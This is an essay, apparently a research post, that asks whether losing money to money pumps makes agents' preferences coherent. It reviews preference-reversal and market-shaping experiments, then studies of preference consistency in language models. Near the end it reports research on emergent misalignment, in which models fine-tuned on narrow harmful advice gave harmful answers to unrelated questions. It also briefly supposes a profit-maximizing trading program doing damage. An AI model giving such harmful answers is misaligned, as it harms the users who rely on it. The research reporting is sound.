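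If prices in this market are always around $16, she can keep bidding $14 forever. Loomes and colleagues conclude that market discipline should eventually bring the price close to the true valuation of the marginal trader, whose bid sets the price, but people whose valuations are far from the price may stay as wrong as they were. A market could therefore reach sensible prices while many people in it still bid mistakenly.

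A slippage tolerance on a decentralized exchange is much like a bid, but the punishment is harsher. In the auction, nobody moves the price to hurt the bidder. A sandwich bot that detects her $14 limit will try to push the price almost up to it, which would cost her nearly $4. She has a strong incentive to set a tighter limit next time, but she could do so without changing her preferences.

The hypothesis also assumes that people already have coherent preferences, which losses reveal by removing the errors. If a trader's preferences really are cyclic, she has no coherent preferences to reveal, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think that losing money would create them.

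### Money pumps in the laboratory

Most experiments with money pumps use preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they refused. Typically, one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and the other offers a small chance of a bigger one. Many people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who first reported the pattern, transcribed an interview with a student who showed it. The safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 and otherwise lost 150. Each is worth about 385 points on average. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he always priced it at 400 and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

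Sarah Lichtenstein, who conducted the interview, talked him through a money pump. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and sell her the safer bet for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points. Before she had finished, he noticed that he was losing, and he asked how many times they were going to go through it.

Later experimenters took real money from people who reversed their preferences. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* and found only four studies that tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In the earliest, from 1985, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that exploiting these reversals cut their average cost by 39% but didn't make them less common, though they were already fairly rare.

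The other three found much larger effects. Chu and Chu (1990) forced people whose choices and prices conflicted to make a cycle of losing trades. Across groups limited to at most two such trades, reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation, and was below 5% after the ninth. In Cherry and Shogren's 2007 experiment, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds.

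Unsurprisingly, people stop giving answers that cost them money within minutes. It matters more for the coherence view that, to some extent, they also behaved differently when nobody could exploit them. As Loomes and colleagues recount, Chu and Chu's subjects avoided reversals on new pairs of bets after losing money on an earlier set. In the 2003 experiment, people who had lost money on one kind of question also became more consistent about purely hypothetical bets, where consistency earned them nothing, including bets whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

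This is the best experimental evidence that exploitation can improve preferences outside the market where it happens, but people may have learned only that they overprice long shots. In the 2003 study, they changed mainly by putting lower prices on long shots, which would by itself reduce reversals with money, hypothetical money and grizzly bears. Cherry and Shogren also found that exploiting people's reversals lowered the prices they put on other unlikely prizes, even though they judged each prize separately. This fits the narrower explanation well, because someone judging a single bet can't be inconsistent between two.

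The losses may not have been necessary either. In one version of the 2007 experiment, Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps with hypothetical examples instead of taking their money, and the same effects appeared. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also revised their choices after seeing that those choices broke a rule they had endorsed. If an explanation works as well as a loss, a trader could get the same benefit from a good tutorial, and someone who loses money without understanding why might not benefit at all.

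To show that the lesson generalizes, an experimenter would have to exploit one kind of incoherence and test for another. They could, for example, exploit people's preference reversals and then look for cycles among three options. But there is little evidence on three-option cycles. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles and found no one who had been continually exploited through a cycle of three or more options. They add that this may be because researchers assumed such incoherence was costly and never looked. These experiments therefore include no equivalent of a trader who cycles through three tokens.

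### Why few people meet a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results reveal much about ordinary markets. In the laboratory, a person gives two conflicting answers, and someone immediately uses both to take her money. They argue that such transparent money pumping usually happens outside the laboratory only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers at the door or by email, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

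Such a rule would partly protect a crypto trader with cyclic preferences. If she ignores every unsolicited message, a dealer who has worked out her cycle can't approach her with a series of bad swaps. But the rule doesn't remove the cycle, so she'll keep paying fees to public pools, where trading doesn't depend on messages, and she still won't have help choosing consistently between three jobs.

Losing money to pools is also a poor way to learn. A trip round the cycle costs her about $90 on a $10,000 holding. At 80% annual volatility, the holding's value typically moves by about $420 in a day, so she might blame the market for the loss, or not notice it because prices rose. Chu and Chu's subjects could do neither, because the prices of their bets didn't move and the experimenter took the money in front of them.

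### Repeated markets without an exploiter

Loomes and colleagues ran auctions to find out what markets do without an exploiter. They recruited 175 students at the University of East Anglia, in 33 groups of five or seven. The long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18, and the safer bet had an 81% chance of paying £4. Each student joined auctions to buy and to sell each bet, and each auction had six rounds. After each round, students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets. The experimenters then picked one auction round or the final choice at random and carried it out for real money.

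They looked at two inconsistencies: preference reversal and the tendency to demand more to sell something than one would pay to buy it.

| | First round | Sixth round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between selling and buying prices in the market, long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Gap between selling and buying prices in the market, safer bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students whose selling prices conflicted with their choice | 59 | 61 |
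| Students whose buying prices conflicted with their choice | 49 | 53 |

By the sixth round, neither gap in market prices was statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual students' gaps also shrank but didn't disappear. For the long shot, the average fell from £1.46 to £0.53. The market discipline hypothesis predicts this pattern. But preference reversals were slightly more common at the end than at the start. With selling prices, the usual kind fell from 49 to 42, while the opposite kind (choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher) rose from 10 to 19.

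Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. People may ask too much and bid too little because they treat the auction as haggling. They miss good trades as a result, and learn to stop haggling as they come to understand the auction. Preference reversal may come from how people arrive at a price. If they start from the £18 prize and adjust downward for the poor odds, they are likely to adjust too little, even if they understand the auction perfectly.

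Such a person also can't learn from the auction that anything is wrong. The bidder in the earlier example feels a loss when she pays $12 only if she knows that the token is worth just $10 to her. A student who sincerely thinks that the long shot is worth £3.75, and buys it for £3.50, believes that she has done well. Her inconsistency appears only when somebody compares her price with her choice. A money pump uses both to make her lose money, but each of these auctions dealt with one bet at a time.

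Six rounds may not have been enough, and the students chose between the bets only once. With more practice, their choices might have come to match their prices. The researchers think this unlikely, because people who face a long series of such choices tend to become more cautious. More students would then have chosen the safer bet while still putting a higher price on the long shot.

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that the market is a "catalyst for rationality". In a 2003 field study, John List found that the most experienced sports card traders had the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. But in 2002 he had found that professional card dealers still made the error of putting a lower value on more of something. So long experience of a real market seems to correct some inconsistencies but not others, even in dealers' judgments about the goods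 they trade for a living.

### Valuations that drift toward prices

Some of what looks like learning may just be people moving their valuations toward the last price they saw, which economists call shaping. If our bidder bids $14 and sees a price of $12, both discipline and shaping predict that she'll bid less next time. If she bids $14 and sees a price of $16, discipline predicts no particular change, since she lost nothing, while shaping predicts a higher bid. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) reports an earlier experiment designed to separate the two explanations, which found direct evidence of shaping in repeated auctions for lotteries.

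The difference matters because many of the experiments that seemed to show that markets correct inconsistency used auctions in which the second-highest bid, or the second-lowest asking price, set the price. A typical buyer then sees prices above her bid, and a typical seller sees prices below what she asked. If both move toward the price, the gap between buyers and sellers closes without anyone discovering what they want. In an experiment with coffee mugs, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler had groups of ten trade under this rule, and the gap shrank. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set the price instead, buyers offered less, sellers asked for more, and the gap grew. If the market revealed people's true valuations, changing the pricing rule shouldn't widen the gap.

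Shaping might also explain some apparent cures for preference reversal. Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less common over five rounds of auctions, but their subjects' asking prices followed the prices they had seen before. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer in which market experience eliminated the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common. If low market prices lowered what people asked for long shots, that would explain the result better than growing coherence would.

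Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested shaping on 204 students. In one experiment, everyone owned a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of paying £50 and a 95% chance of paying £1, worth £3.45 on average. Before trading, they had to predict the price in another group by picking a range from a list. The list ran down from "£20 or more" for half of them and up from £1 for the other half. It contained no information about the ticket, but in the first round the average market price was £10.19 in groups whose list started high and £6.90 in groups whose list started low. After eight rounds the prices were £6.33 and £4.38, so trading had lowered both without removing the effect of the list.

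A second experiment removed market discipline. Some students owned a ticket with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, worth £3.40 on average. The experimenters put them in markets with owners of much better tickets, so that the price was always between £7 and £9. Most of them sold at a very good price every time, so they had nothing to correct. Even so, the highest price they would refuse rose on average from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In ordinary markets for the same ticket, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

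The experimenters then moved these students into markets where everyone owned the same poor ticket. Anyone who demanded too much there would fail to sell, and prices fell. But after eight rounds the average price was still £4.42, compared with £3.68 among students who had never seen the high prices. Isoni and colleagues don't conclude that people have no preferences of their own. The students lowered their demands as soon as they joined the new market, before seeing any prices there, as though they had some idea of what the ticket was worth to them.

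Shaping could make a trader coherent. Bots keep the prices of heavily traded tokens consistent with one another, so if a trader comes to value each token at its market price, she will rank the tokens by price and her preference cycle will disappear. But she will have copied the market's ranking without sorting out her own, and she will have to copy it again when prices change. This coherence also won't spread very far outside the market, because friendships and career choices don't come with a price to copy.

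### Which preference gives way

Suppose the three-token trader, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, decides to reform. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Her favorite becomes B if she reverses the first, C if she reverses the second, and A if she reverses the third. Her loss is three fees whichever she chooses, so it gives her a reason to change a preference but doesn't show which one. Two traders with identical losses could therefore end up with different favorites.

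It isn't obvious that she should change, even from her own point of view. As Katja Grace suggests, she could decide that the money was well spent, because she would be judging the loss by the same preferences that caused it.

Incoherence in one valuation can spread to others. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If she thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then by her own valuations it is worth both one apple and two. Through enough of these exchanges, she can get from any amount of money to any other without making a trade she minds. An agent that took all its valuations equally seriously would be indifferent between nearly everything, and would have no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

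People hold some of their preferences more firmly than others, so they don't reason like this. The student Lichtenstein interviewed was sure that he would rather play the safer bet and that it was worth 400 points, the most it could pay. His price for the long shot had already varied by 150 points, and he said he would reconsider it first. Cherry and colleagues' subjects changed their prices for the long shots when they lost real money. They seem to have ended their cycles by changing the answer they were least sure of, which fits Grace's expectation that agents will keep roughly the preferences they had.

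But even the student wasn't persuaded. To escape the pump, he would have had to price the long shot below 400 points. He thought this would only make him "look rational", since he didn't want to sell the bet for 399. He also didn't want to choose it over the safer bet. By the end of the interview he had changed none of his three answers, though he promised to think about it.

This raises a doubt about the experiments in which reversals did disappear. Some subjects may have learned to report prices that nobody could exploit without changing their preferences. The spillover to hypothetical bets counts against this, because subjects had nothing to gain there by hiding their preferences, but they could have kept giving safe answers out of habit. A trader with cyclic preferences over tokens may also be equally sure of all three preferences, and so have no vague answer to give up. In that case,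 these experiments don't help us predict which preference she would drop, if any.

### Making money without wanting only money

Doing well in markets may not require general coherence. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, estimated several probabilities connected with a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their estimates under Bayes' rule had zero correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, more than 800 people made choices on 72 problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Neither study involved trading, but a market that pays people for being right wouldn't necessarily make them consistent.

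An agent can also be coherent, trade well and have a goal other than profit. Suppose a program does nothing but maximize trading profits. A second program calculates what the first would do and makes the same trade if it is legal, but does nothing if it isn't. The second program's preferences are only about whether its own actions follow this rule, so a utility function that assigns 1 to following it and 0 to breaking it represents them, with no value placed on money. The second program is no easier to exploit than the first, and it earns the same amount except on illegal trades.

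Those refusals may cost little. If the first program earns 10% a year, including half a percentage point from illegal trades, the second earns 9.5% and is about 4.5% poorer after ten years. Selection would slowly shift wealth toward the first program unless fines or confiscations made up the difference, but the second could stay in business for a very long time. Market losses would push it to copy good trades more accurately without pushing it to care about money.

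A trading program that follows the rules might be harder to build than one that only maximizes profit. A developer can score a program on its profits every day, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One solution is to train a program for profit and then train another to imitate it within the rules, though this requires a second training run. A very capable profit-maximizer might also do damage before anyone had made the safer copy. These difficulties for developers do not come from exploitation.

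Preferences can also be limited in scope. A chess program that considers only legal moves is extremely hard to beat, and it has no preferences about anything except chess. A trading program could be just as hard to exploit in crypto markets and have no preferences about the rest of the world. Its preferences outside those markets would be neither coherent nor incoherent, because there would be none for losses to correct.

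### Preferences in language models

Researchers can test how consistently language models choose between things that no market trades. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. Larger models had fewer preference cycles, and for the largest the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires.

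This is good evidence that agents can become more coherent as they become more capable, but no one had to exploit these models to make them so. They learned mostly by predicting text and from human or automated ratings of their answers. If anything, their consistency about a wide range of outcomes makes market punishment look less important. They may have absorbed some of that consistency from human writing, or larger models may just understand the questions better.

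The measurements may also overstate how settled the preferences are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences and cultural values that models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. Forced choices can also hide gaps in a ranking. The collector who couldn't rank two artworks would still have to name one, and a researcher who saw only her answer might take it for a preference. A model could therefore have a low rate of cycles and still have many gaps in its ranking, which is the kind of incoherence that is hardest to exploit with a money pump.

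Other experiments show that training a model on narrow economic decisions can affect what it does elsewhere, including how it describes itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. Nothing in the examples described this pattern or mentioned a taste for risk. Afterward, the models described themselves as bold and inclined to take risks.

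But the models learned by imitating examples, without losing money or being penalized for inconsistency. A taste for risk also isn't incoherent, so the experiment shows that a trait can spread from one setting to another, but not that coherence can. A model's description of itself may also differ from the choices it would make.

Narrow training can spread worse traits than boldness. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, one of them risky financial advice. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions in up to 40% of cases. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,100 economics problems, partly by rewarding correct answers, and the model then did better in strategic games with other agents. Both experiments concern transfer from economic material,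 and the second is closer to market discipline because the reward depended on what the model did. But getting an economics problem wrong is different from losing money on a trade, and playing a game well doesn't require consistent preferences about anything outside it.

A person who loses $90 may remember it, but losing money doesn't change a language model's weights, so a developer has to train the model on the results. DX Research Group trained a model on its agents' past decisions, but tested it only on more trading decisions. A better test would start with a model that has measurable preference cycles, both among tokens and among outcomes with no price, such as jobs, laws or works of art. One copy would train on trading profits in a market where going round a cycle costs money, and another would train for just as long in a market where all swaps are free and prices never move. If the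 first copy lost its cycles among tokens but kept those among unpriced outcomes, the losses would have taught it only how to trade. If it lost both, and the second copy didn't, market losses would have made its preferences more coherent in general.
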